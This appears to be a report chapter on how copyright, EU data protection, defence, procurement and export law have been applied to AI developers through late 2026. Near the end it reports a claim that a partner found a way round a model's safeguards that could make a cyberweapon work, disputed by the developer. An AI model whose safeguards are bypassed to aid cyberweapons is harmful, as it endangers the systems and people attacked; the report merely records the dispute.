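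Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was more than a quarter's revenue when the company agreed to it, but a year later the company was taking in that much every eight days. Its revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when it settled, and $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026. It had also announced $13 billion of new investment three days before the settlement became public. Damages for past copying are a fixed sum, so they matter less and less to a company that grows twelvefold in a year, although the same bill would have destroyed almost any smaller firm.

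The settlement did not slow Anthropic's development directly either. The company had to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to withdraw or retrain any model. Alsup had also described a lawful alternative, which was to buy and scan the books. If that cost $20 a book, Anthropic could have acquired every title on the list for less than $10 million.

### The newspapers against OpenAI

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the court in Manhattan has since combined its case with those of other news publishers. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers together assert rights in 10.8 million works. The Times's complaint asks for money and for a court order to destroy models that incorporate its articles.

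In October 2026 the two sides filed their main arguments on summary judgment, a ruling a judge can make without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. OpenAI argues that training was transformative, as the Californian judges had found, and that the *Ross* ruling does not apply. It also says the publishers confuse training with a separate feature that lets ChatGPT fetch current web pages. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in a sample of 20 million conversations. That is very rare, but at that rate a billion conversations would include about 1,200.

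OpenAI also disputes that the publishers own or registered millions of the articles, and that each article should count separately for damages. The second point alone could greatly reduce the figures in the table. If a whole day's newspaper counted as one work, the publisher would receive one award for a hundred articles in it, instead of a hundred awards.

The publishers filed 76 pages in reply to OpenAI's and Microsoft's own motions for summary judgment. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises their argument that neither training nor fetching pages is fair use, and that putting articles online did not give AI companies implied permission to copy them. According to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*, the publishers accused the companies of wanting to be able to copy entire articles freely.

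In September the federal government sided with OpenAI, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Ross tried to use the same statement in its appeal, and Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters denied its relevance. OpenAI later published extracts from 20 supportive filings by authors, librarians, law professors, a venture capital firm and others.

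OpenAI's selection left out a filing in support of neither side by the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. The foundation argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If the judge agrees, OpenAI would have to change or pay for that one feature, but could go on training models as before. The motions were still pending in November 2026.

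### Germany and Britain

European courts cannot apply a general fair use defence, and two of them have disagreed on whether a trained model contains copies of its training data.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Simple prompts made ChatGPT produce the lyrics almost word for word. On 11 November 2025 the regional court in Munich held that the model had memorised the lyrics, that storing them in its parameters was copying, and that OpenAI was liable. European Union law lets people copy works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, unless the owner objects in a suitable form. The court held that this exception covers copying a text to analyse it, but not keeping the text in the model afterwards.

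A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, accused Stability of training an image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of its pictures. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain. It still claimed that the model itself was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this claim because Stable Diffusion's parameters did not store the photographs. She found only a limited breach of trademark law, over images that reproduced Getty's watermark. That December, Getty received permission to appeal the copyright ruling.

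The evidence partly explains the different results, since the Munich judges had seen the model output the lyrics. But if other courts adopted the Munich view, a developer might be liable for offering a model in their country even if it had trained the model lawfully elsewhere. The London view makes it much easier to avoid liability by training abroad. Japan, for example, has allowed copying for data analysis since 2019, even for commercial purposes, unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

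German law doesn't forbid training in general either. In December 2025, an appeals court in Hamburg upheld a ruling that the non-profit LAION had lawfully copied a photographer's picture while assembling a public dataset of images and captions.

### Delay and reliance

Wilf-Townsend argues that the slow pace of American courts has itself favoured the AI companies. In the first months of 2026, the docket (the court's list of filings and orders) in the Times case went from entry 1,082, a request for some of Microsoft's records, to entry 1,266, a letter about an expert's deposition. In the same months, Anthropic's annual rate of revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. The docket had more than 1,300 entries by May, and its numbering had passed 2,200 by late October.

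A lot of money now depends on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. Wilf-Townsend calculates that the AI investment Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 would rank 25th among the world's economies, just behind Sweden's. Fair use law is vague enough that a judge could write a respectable opinion for either side, but Wilf-Townsend thinks few judges would use that freedom to wreck a major industry. He also expects the Supreme Court to avoid the question until a lower court threatens the industry's finances or the appeals courts disagree on something important. He tends to want the developers to win, so he has no obvious motive to complain that delay is helping them.

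The results so far fit his argument. Courts have ruled against AI companies when the ruling would do the industry little harm. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross, which had closed five years earlier. Alsup punished Anthropic's piracy and approved its training, and the Munich case concerned nine songs. But a simpler explanation for much of this is that judges decide the cases in front of them. Ross copied a direct competitor's work, and Anthropic downloaded pirated books.

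Earlier cases suggest that public reliance on a technology affects the remedy more than the finding of liability. Four of the nine justices would have ruled against the Betamax after millions of people had bought one, though by then the studios' lawyer was asking only for a royalty. Under a 2006 Supreme Court decision on patents, *eBay v. MercExchange*, an owner who wins has no automatic right to an injunction. The judge must consider whether money would be enough, which side would suffer more, and the public interest. A judge who found that OpenAI had infringed could therefore order it to pay and leave ChatGPT running. That outcome becomes more likely as more people and businesses depend on a model.

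*Bartz* also shows that delay isn't inevitable. Alsup ruled on fair use ten months after the authors sued, and the parties settled two and a half months later. Wilf-Townsend wants other judges to use their powers to speed up AI cases in the same way.

### Would a loss stop American developers?

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, told the Copyright Office in 2023 that copyright liability would kill or seriously hamper the development of models. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that if Chinese developers could use copyrighted data freely and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". In July President Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from.

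Chhabria called the idea that rulings for authors would stop the technology "ridiculous". He reasoned that if the companies need the books as badly as they claim, they will find a way to pay for them. Some already pay publishers. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. HarperCollins, a book publisher that News Corp also owns, offered authors a deal under which an AI company paid $5,000 to use a title for three years. At that price, licences for every book in the Anthropic settlement would cost about $2.4 billion, roughly two weeks of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

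OpenAI's argument about China assumes that a defeat would leave American companies with no data, that they could not train abroad, and that Chinese law is more generous. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to use lawful sources and respect intellectual property, although foreign authors may find those rules hard to enforce.

The developers' argument is stronger for the open web. A company can negotiate with a newspaper or a book publisher, but a large web dataset contains billions of pages by people who are hard to find and whose contributions are each worth a fraction of a cent. If courts required permission for every page, much of this text might be unusable at any price. Congress could solve the problem with a statutory licence, as it did for piano rolls, but has not.

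A developer can build a competent small model without copying anyone's work unlawfully. In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two small models on it. The models performed about as well as Meta's 2023 models of similar size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. Nobody has published a comparable test at the scale of a frontier model, which needs far more data.

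Licensing would be much harder for small companies. A start-up with $50 million could not pay $2.4 billion for books, and a rights holder can refuse a company that threatens it, as Thomson Reuters refused Ross. The largest AI companies can spread the cost over hundreds of millions of users. If courts required licences, the most likely result would be fewer developers, with the richest ones still training models. Apple gained a similar advantage over music start-ups after Napster closed. A licence requirement would do little to slow the most capable models, which come from the companies best able to pay. It might, however, reduce the number of open-weight models, because a developer that gives a model away has less revenue to pay for licences.

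### What has changed so far

No American court is known to have ordered a frontier developer to stop training or withdraw a model because of copyright. Wilf-Townsend saw no obvious ill effects on developers from years of legal uncertainty. Copyright has affected how the large companies get their data, leading them to buy licences and books, much more than it has affected how much they train.

Copyright has had a stronger effect on companies that generate music. The major record labels sued two start-ups, Suno and Udio, in June 2024, and asked for up to $150,000 per song. In October 2025 Udio settled with Universal Music, stopped letting users download the songs they made, and agreed to build a new service on licensed recordings. A month later Suno settled with Warner Music and agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026. A few labels own most popular recordings, so a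 start-up cannot train a music model on hits without facing all of them. Text has millions of owners, so no small group of them could make a similar demand of OpenAI.

Developers may also have become more secretive. Meta's paper on its first Llama model, published in February 2023, listed the sources of its training data, including Books3, a collection that contained pirated books. The writers who sued Meta in *Kadrey* that July cited the paper. Later that month, the Llama 2 paper described the training data only as coming from publicly available sources. Meta might have cut the list to protect trade secrets from competitors. But a company that publishes its sources now gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to find out whether a model's training data included, say, instructions for making dangerous pathogens.

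## European data protection law and AI services

Data protection regulators in the European Union can order a company to stop using people's data without going to court first, whereas copyright owners who object to AI training must sue and wait, usually while the model stays on sale. Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data in March 2023, and Italians lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks. In an opinion piece for The Information that June, M.R. Leiser argued that courts had tended to sympathise with technology companies over copyright, but that privacy was different.

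The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and began to apply it in May 2018. It governs the use of any information about an identifiable living person, and it binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Its drafters did not have chatbots in mind, but they wanted the rules to apply to any technology. A language model's training data contains names, addresses and rumours from millions of web pages, so the regulation covers training as well as users' later conversations with the model.

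A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and the regulation lists six. Consent is the best known, but a developer cannot ask everyone whose name appears on the web. Developers mostly rely on "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned, though those people can object.

People can also demand that a company correct false information about them. This is easy in a customer database but very hard in a language model, which has no single record to edit. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI could not fix it.

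Each member state has its own regulator, which can restrict or ban a company's use of data and fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €20 million if that is more. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the regulators together, advised that a regulator could order a company to erase a model it had trained unlawfully. No regulator appears to have ordered this for a large language model.

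### The Italian order

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The fault affected 440 Italian users, according to *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026). Ten days later the Italian regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

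The breach prompted the order, but the Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models, and had not told people it was doing so. It also said that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI's terms excluded them.

On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to publish a privacy notice, choose consent or legitimate interest as its legal basis for training, and let people object to the use of their data, including those who had never used ChatGPT. It also had to ask users their age, plan a stronger age check, and run an information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI met enough of these conditions for the service to return on 28 April.

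Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, did not require OpenAI to withdraw or retrain any model. OpenAI said it was technically impossible to correct false statements about people, so the Garante accepted a procedure for deleting them instead. The first age check asked users to confirm that they were old enough. Still, the privacy notice and the right to opt out of training applied across Europe. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily.

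The Garante's order worked quickly because one official body could act alone and ChatGPT was only four months old. The Post Office took about a year to win its case against Edison's telephone company. But the Garante, like the Postmaster General, used its power to bargain, and it wanted a chatbot that complied with the law. OpenAI could meet most of the conditions by changing its website.

### The fine and the Rome court

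The Garante continued its investigation after the ban ended, and in December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", as Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024) reports. The fine also covered OpenAI's failure to check users' ages, inform users properly, report the March breach to the Garante, and carry out the campaign the regulator had ordered. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned.

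OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision because the wrong regulator had made it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it has its main European office. OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. But the Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had charged the company and nine months before it decided the case.

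The Garante argued that OpenAI had committed these violations before that date, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge, Damiana Colla, held that an unfinished case had to move with the company, whatever kind of violation it concerned. Regulators in other countries had already passed their files to Dublin. Colla did not rule on OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga criticized the court for never examining whether OpenAI had complied with the law.

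OpenAI therefore escaped the fine by opening an office while the case was pending. xAI had gained a similar advantage by putting its turbines in a state with a more accommodating regulator. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European regulator had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT by March 2026, although several had opened investigations in 2023.

The judgment leaves one route open, because the regulation lets any national regulator take urgent temporary measures, for up to three months, to protect people in its own country. Another regulator could still do what Italy did in 2023, but it would have to show urgency, and normally only Ireland's regulator could make the order permanent.

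### Programmers during the ban

The ban let economists study the sudden loss of a popular AI service in a rich country. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky of Monash University used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared about 1,800 users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France, using a difference-in-differences design like the studies of cloud investment and medical implants. They measured output mainly by "releases", finished versions of a program that other people can install.

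In the first two working days of the ban, Italian programmers who belonged to an organisation were about 50 per cent less likely to publish a release. The effect disappeared over the next three working days. Meanwhile, Italians looked for ways around the block. On the first Monday, Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a scale where 100 is the highest level in the period. Over the week, about 9 per cent more people used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had lost time finding these workarounds.

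The evidence that output fell was weak. Only about 24 in 1,000 of these programmers published a release on a normal day, and the study found no significant fall in its three broader measures of activity. It also found no effect among programmers with no listed organisation.

A later paper with more data, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced this one. It compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before and after the ban. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of code Italians produced. Less experienced programmers, those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. Project owners also accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced programmers produced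 about as much as before but closed slightly fewer reported problems.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing beginners down, though they concede that the chatbot may simply have distracted them. They also list reasons to expect a small effect. GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, still worked in Italy, and so did other chatbots. They could observe only a few days, because the Easter holiday began on 7 April.

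*Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same ban over 16 weeks, with France and Portugal for comparison, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that access to ChatGPT raised programmers' productivity by about 6 per cent. The longer period makes this estimate more informative about ordinary work, but it also leaves more time for other events to affect one country and not the others. All these studies concern a chatbot much less capable than current ones. They show that a national block on a website is easy to get around, but they are little help in estimating how much harm a ban would do now that many companies have built AI into their own software.

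### Meta's year without European posts

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. Meta planned to start training its models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe on 26 June 2024. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in eleven countries, and on 14 June Meta agreed to pause the plan at the Irish commission's request.

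The pause lasted until 27 May 2025. During it, the Irish commission asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models, which the board published in December 2024. Meta made its notices to users clearer and its objection form easier to use. It also agreed to remove identifying details from the data and to filter what the models produced. In both the original and the revised versions, Meta used adults' public posts, relied on legitimate interest, and left it to users to object instead of asking for their consent. The Cross-Border Data Forum therefore seems too generous in saying that the new terms "bore little resemblance" to the original proposal.

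German courts declined to stop Meta from resuming AI training on users' posts. On 23 May 2025 the higher regional court in Cologne refused an urgent injunction sought by a consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia. After a summary assessment, the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and no equally effective alternative. They noted that users could object or make their posts private. In August, when Meta had been training on the posts for more than two months, a court in Schleswig rejected a similar application by a Dutch foundation because the foundation had waited too long for the matter to be urgent.

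The pause did not stop Meta from developing models, because it had plenty of other data. It released Llama 3.1, then its largest open-weight model, in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. The pause affected European users more. Meta said in June 2024 that without European data it could offer only a second-rate version of its assistant, Meta AI, and delayed the European launch. The assistant reached the EU in March 2025, about eighteen months after its American launch. Meta had still not trained on European posts, so it could launch without them. The company also refused to license the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 to people and companies in the EU, blaming unpredictable European regulation.

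Other companies had similar but shorter delays. Google opened its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023, but reached the EU only in July, after the Irish commission said Google had not given it enough information. In August 2024 the commission asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X, Elon Musk's social network, from using Europeans' posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between May and August, and the case ended in September. The commission opened a new inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

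### Italy and DeepSeek

The Garante used its emergency power again in January 2025, against the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose chatbot had just become one of the most downloaded apps in the world. The regulator asked what personal data the company collected, where it stored the data and whether it used them for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

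OpenAI negotiated and returned within a month, but DeepSeek did not, and the Cross-Border Data Forum reports that the ban on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026. DeepSeek had no European office, so it could not use the one-stop shop as OpenAI did.

The Garante's order closed off DeepSeek's app, but people in Italy could still use its main model, R1, because it was open-weight. They could run it themselves or use a copy on another company's servers, and Microsoft had begun offering R1 to its cloud customers the day before the order. People who used R1 in these ways did not send their data to DeepSeek, so the order probably protected some people's privacy. It would not have protected anyone from a dangerous capability in the model itself, and DeepSeek went on to release better models during 2025.

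### Effects on apps and investment

Most studies of the GDPR's wider effects on technology use data from the months around May 2018, when it began to apply. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Android app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the regulation took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of user demand and app launches, they estimated that the regulation would reduce consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run.

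The timing of the exits is striking, but the study relies heavily on comparing the app store before and after the regulation. Developers all over the world had European users, so no large group of apps was clearly unaffected. Many of the departing apps also had few users. The loss to consumers comes mostly from an estimate of the successful apps that nobody launched, and it does not account for the value of the extra privacy.

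*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared European start-ups with American ones. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, European technology firms made about 18 per cent fewer venture deals a week than the comparison predicted, and the average deal raised about 40 per cent less. The declines were largest for the youngest firms. The study covers only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. Any money that moved from Europe to the United States would also count twice, as a European loss and an American gain.

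The regulation sometimes benefited large companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors shortly after the regulation took effect. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than to drop Google or Facebook, so the supplier market became about 17 per cent more concentrated. Most of this effect had faded by the end of 2018, though not among advertising suppliers.

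These studies suggest that a general rule can stop many small projects even if nobody intended it to. They are a poor guide to frontier AI, because its developers can afford lawyers and have a strong reason to enter a market of 450 million people. The visible effect on those companies has been delays of one to about eighteen months in offering particular products to Europeans.

### The proposal to amend the regulation

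European lawmakers are now considering whether to loosen the old rule, as American states did for ride-hailing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes. One clause would state that companies may develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest. Another would tolerate sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in training data by accident. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data.

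The Council, where national governments negotiate, changed its position on the AI clause. Latvia objected in comments published by the Council of the EU (2026) that an exception for one technology would undermine the regulation's technological neutrality. In April 2026 a draft compromise rejected the clause, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the rejection as final. In June the Council postponed its agreement after eight countries led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

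The governments restored the clause in the position they adopted on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Companies could use personal data for AI without consent, but people would keep the right to object. A company that found sensitive data in its training set would have to delete the data or, if it could not, keep them out of the model's answers (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The governments left the definition of personal data unchanged (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Germany had wanted an assessment of the package's likely effects first.

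Commentators disagree about how much the clause would change. Cornelißen points out that developers already rely on legitimate interest, and thinks a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the text would in effect always settle that weighing in the company's favour, even for old chats and for people who have never used an AI product. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation". Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommends adopting both AI clauses.

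Either reading would make it harder for a regulator to repeat the Garante's main argument of 2023, that a developer had no legal basis for training. The regulator could still act over false information, poor notices or missing protection for children, but a company can usually fix those product problems without changing the model.

The European Parliament must still agree its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, and then negotiate with the Council. On 19 November 2026 a coalition of civil society groups urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). Another part of the Commission's package, which postponed deadlines in the EU's new AI Act, has been law since July. The data protection changes had not passed by early December 2026, so the 2016 rules still governed the use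 of personal data for AI training.

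## Emergency, procurement, charity and competition law applied to AI companies

European data protection regulators have mostly changed what developers tell their users and which products they offer. Several American laws give officials more direct power over frontier developers, including over how they train a model and whom they let use it. Congress and the states wrote these laws for wars, exports, government purchasing, charities and cartels.

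### Reporting large training runs

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could steer industry towards military needs. On 30 October 2023 President Biden used it to make companies report on their largest AI models. The duty began as soon as a company showed that it intended to build a model that would take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, a threshold California later put in S.B. 1047. The company had to describe the training, say who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how it protected them, and hand over the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm.

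*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 report by the legal think tank LawAI, traces the duty mainly to section 705 of the Act, which lets the president collect information from industry. Officials had mostly used that section for one-off surveys of defence suppliers, and had last surveyed American AI companies in 1994. Biden's requirement had no end date. Some Republicans and industry groups objected that a law about production could not justify restrictions. LawAI thought this argument was weak, and had found no lawsuit against the order.

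The Commerce Department began requiring reports by late January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the rule never took effect. The reporting duty had lasted about a year. It did not require companies to delay training runs, and there is no sign that any did.

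### What other existing powers could compel

LawAI examined whether existing powers could together make up a licensing system for frontier models. It concluded that they could not, though several could provide parts of one. The table lists the five laws or powers it thought most promising, with the Defense Production Act split into two entries.

| Power | What it could make a company do | Use on AI so far |
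|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Report on training, security and safety tests | Reports from large developers, 2024 to January 2025 |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Fill government orders first, or wait for scarce chips | No known order to a frontier developer |
| Export Administration Regulations | Get a licence before sending an item or technology abroad | Advanced chips for China since 2022; two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
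| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Stop dealings that involve foreign interests, once the president declares an emergency | Limits on American investment in Chinese AI |
| Conditions on federal money | Accept the government's terms in exchange for a grant or contract | Pentagon demands for fewer limits on use, 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Stop unfair or deceptive conduct | Order to a photo app to delete its face-recognition models, 2021 |

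Title I comes closest to a power to slow development. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, a term Congress has widened to cover many kinds of emergency. In theory the government could reserve chips for developers that met safety standards, or order the others to prioritise different work. But no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the Covid pandemic officials used a related power to increase production of masks and ventilators, which is much closer to what Congress intended than ordering a company to make less of something.

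Export controls have a gap for dangerous AI. They generally do not apply to software that anyone can freely obtain, so LawAI concluded that they could not normally stop a developer from publishing an open-weight model.

### Why American courts resist new uses of old laws

In 2020 a federal health agency barred landlords across the country from evicting tenants, relying on a 1944 law about controlling disease. The Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021, reasoning that Congress would have spoken clearly if it had meant to give an agency so much power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power stations, the Court named this approach the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, an agency that claims authority over a matter of great economic or political importance must point to clear permission in a statute, and a broad phrase in an old law may not be enough.

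In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. For the previous forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reading if it was reasonable. An agency that stretches an old definition to cover AI must now persuade a judge that its reading is the best one.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Court held, six to three, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 did not authorise President Trump's tariffs. The Act lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought an ordinary reading of the words was enough. A president who used the same Act to license AI models would face a similar argument.

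In the 1880 telephone case, British judges asked whether the words of the telegraph Acts covered the telephone. American judges ask this too, but they also ask whether Congress meant to give an agency control of a whole industry. The second question makes it harder for regulators to use old statutes, but it does not hinder owners who sue over copyright or parents who sue over a chatbot.

Mark, a legal researcher, and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluded in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that officials would need a new statute to make developers get approval for their models. Speech law is another obstacle. In the 1990s the US government required an arms export licence for an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote as an academic project. A federal court agreed with Bernstein that software could be protected speech, but no ruling in his case binds other courts.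 Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used for training but not a model's weights. On their reading, the government could require approval before a release but would find it much harder to keep AI research secret.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on use

Courts defer more to the government on defence, as Anthropic found in 2026. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the wording. Officials also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production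 Act to make the company supply Claude on their terms.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, and on 3 March he made a formal finding. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department also barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

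Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws. One was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress passed when it was worried about Russian antivirus software and Chinese telecoms equipment. Its definition of a supply-chain risk covers sabotage and spying, and also manipulating a product's design to disrupt its use. Anthropic had disclosed its limits and written them into a contract. It argued that the department was punishing it for its views.

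The company had to challenge the two laws in different courts, and the results conflict:

- **California.** A federal judge blocked one designation in late March and ruled in August that it was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.
- **Washington.** The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it heard the case. It set a limited financial loss to one company against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

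Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the Washington majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and keep it out of defence work, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The 180 days had already run out by then.

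On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility or bad motive, and that he had not given the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has overturned three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

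The label did not stop Anthropic from training models or selling them to anyone else. The company warned the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but its revenue kept growing quickly. The more serious effect may be on safety limits, because the government used an old law against a developer for restricting dangerous uses. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the announcement. Nobody has shown that other developers loosened their limits because of the case, but they now know that refusing the Pentagon can lead to such a label.

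### The export order of June 2026

Three months later the government used another old law, this time to take frontier models off the market. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, a related model, had stronger hacking abilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

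The two sides disagree about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. The company argued that holding every developer to this standard would stop almost all new releases.

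Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it require a single company to get a licence without warning or public comment. It had often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal basis at least plausible, because the export regulations cover technology as well as goods and treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

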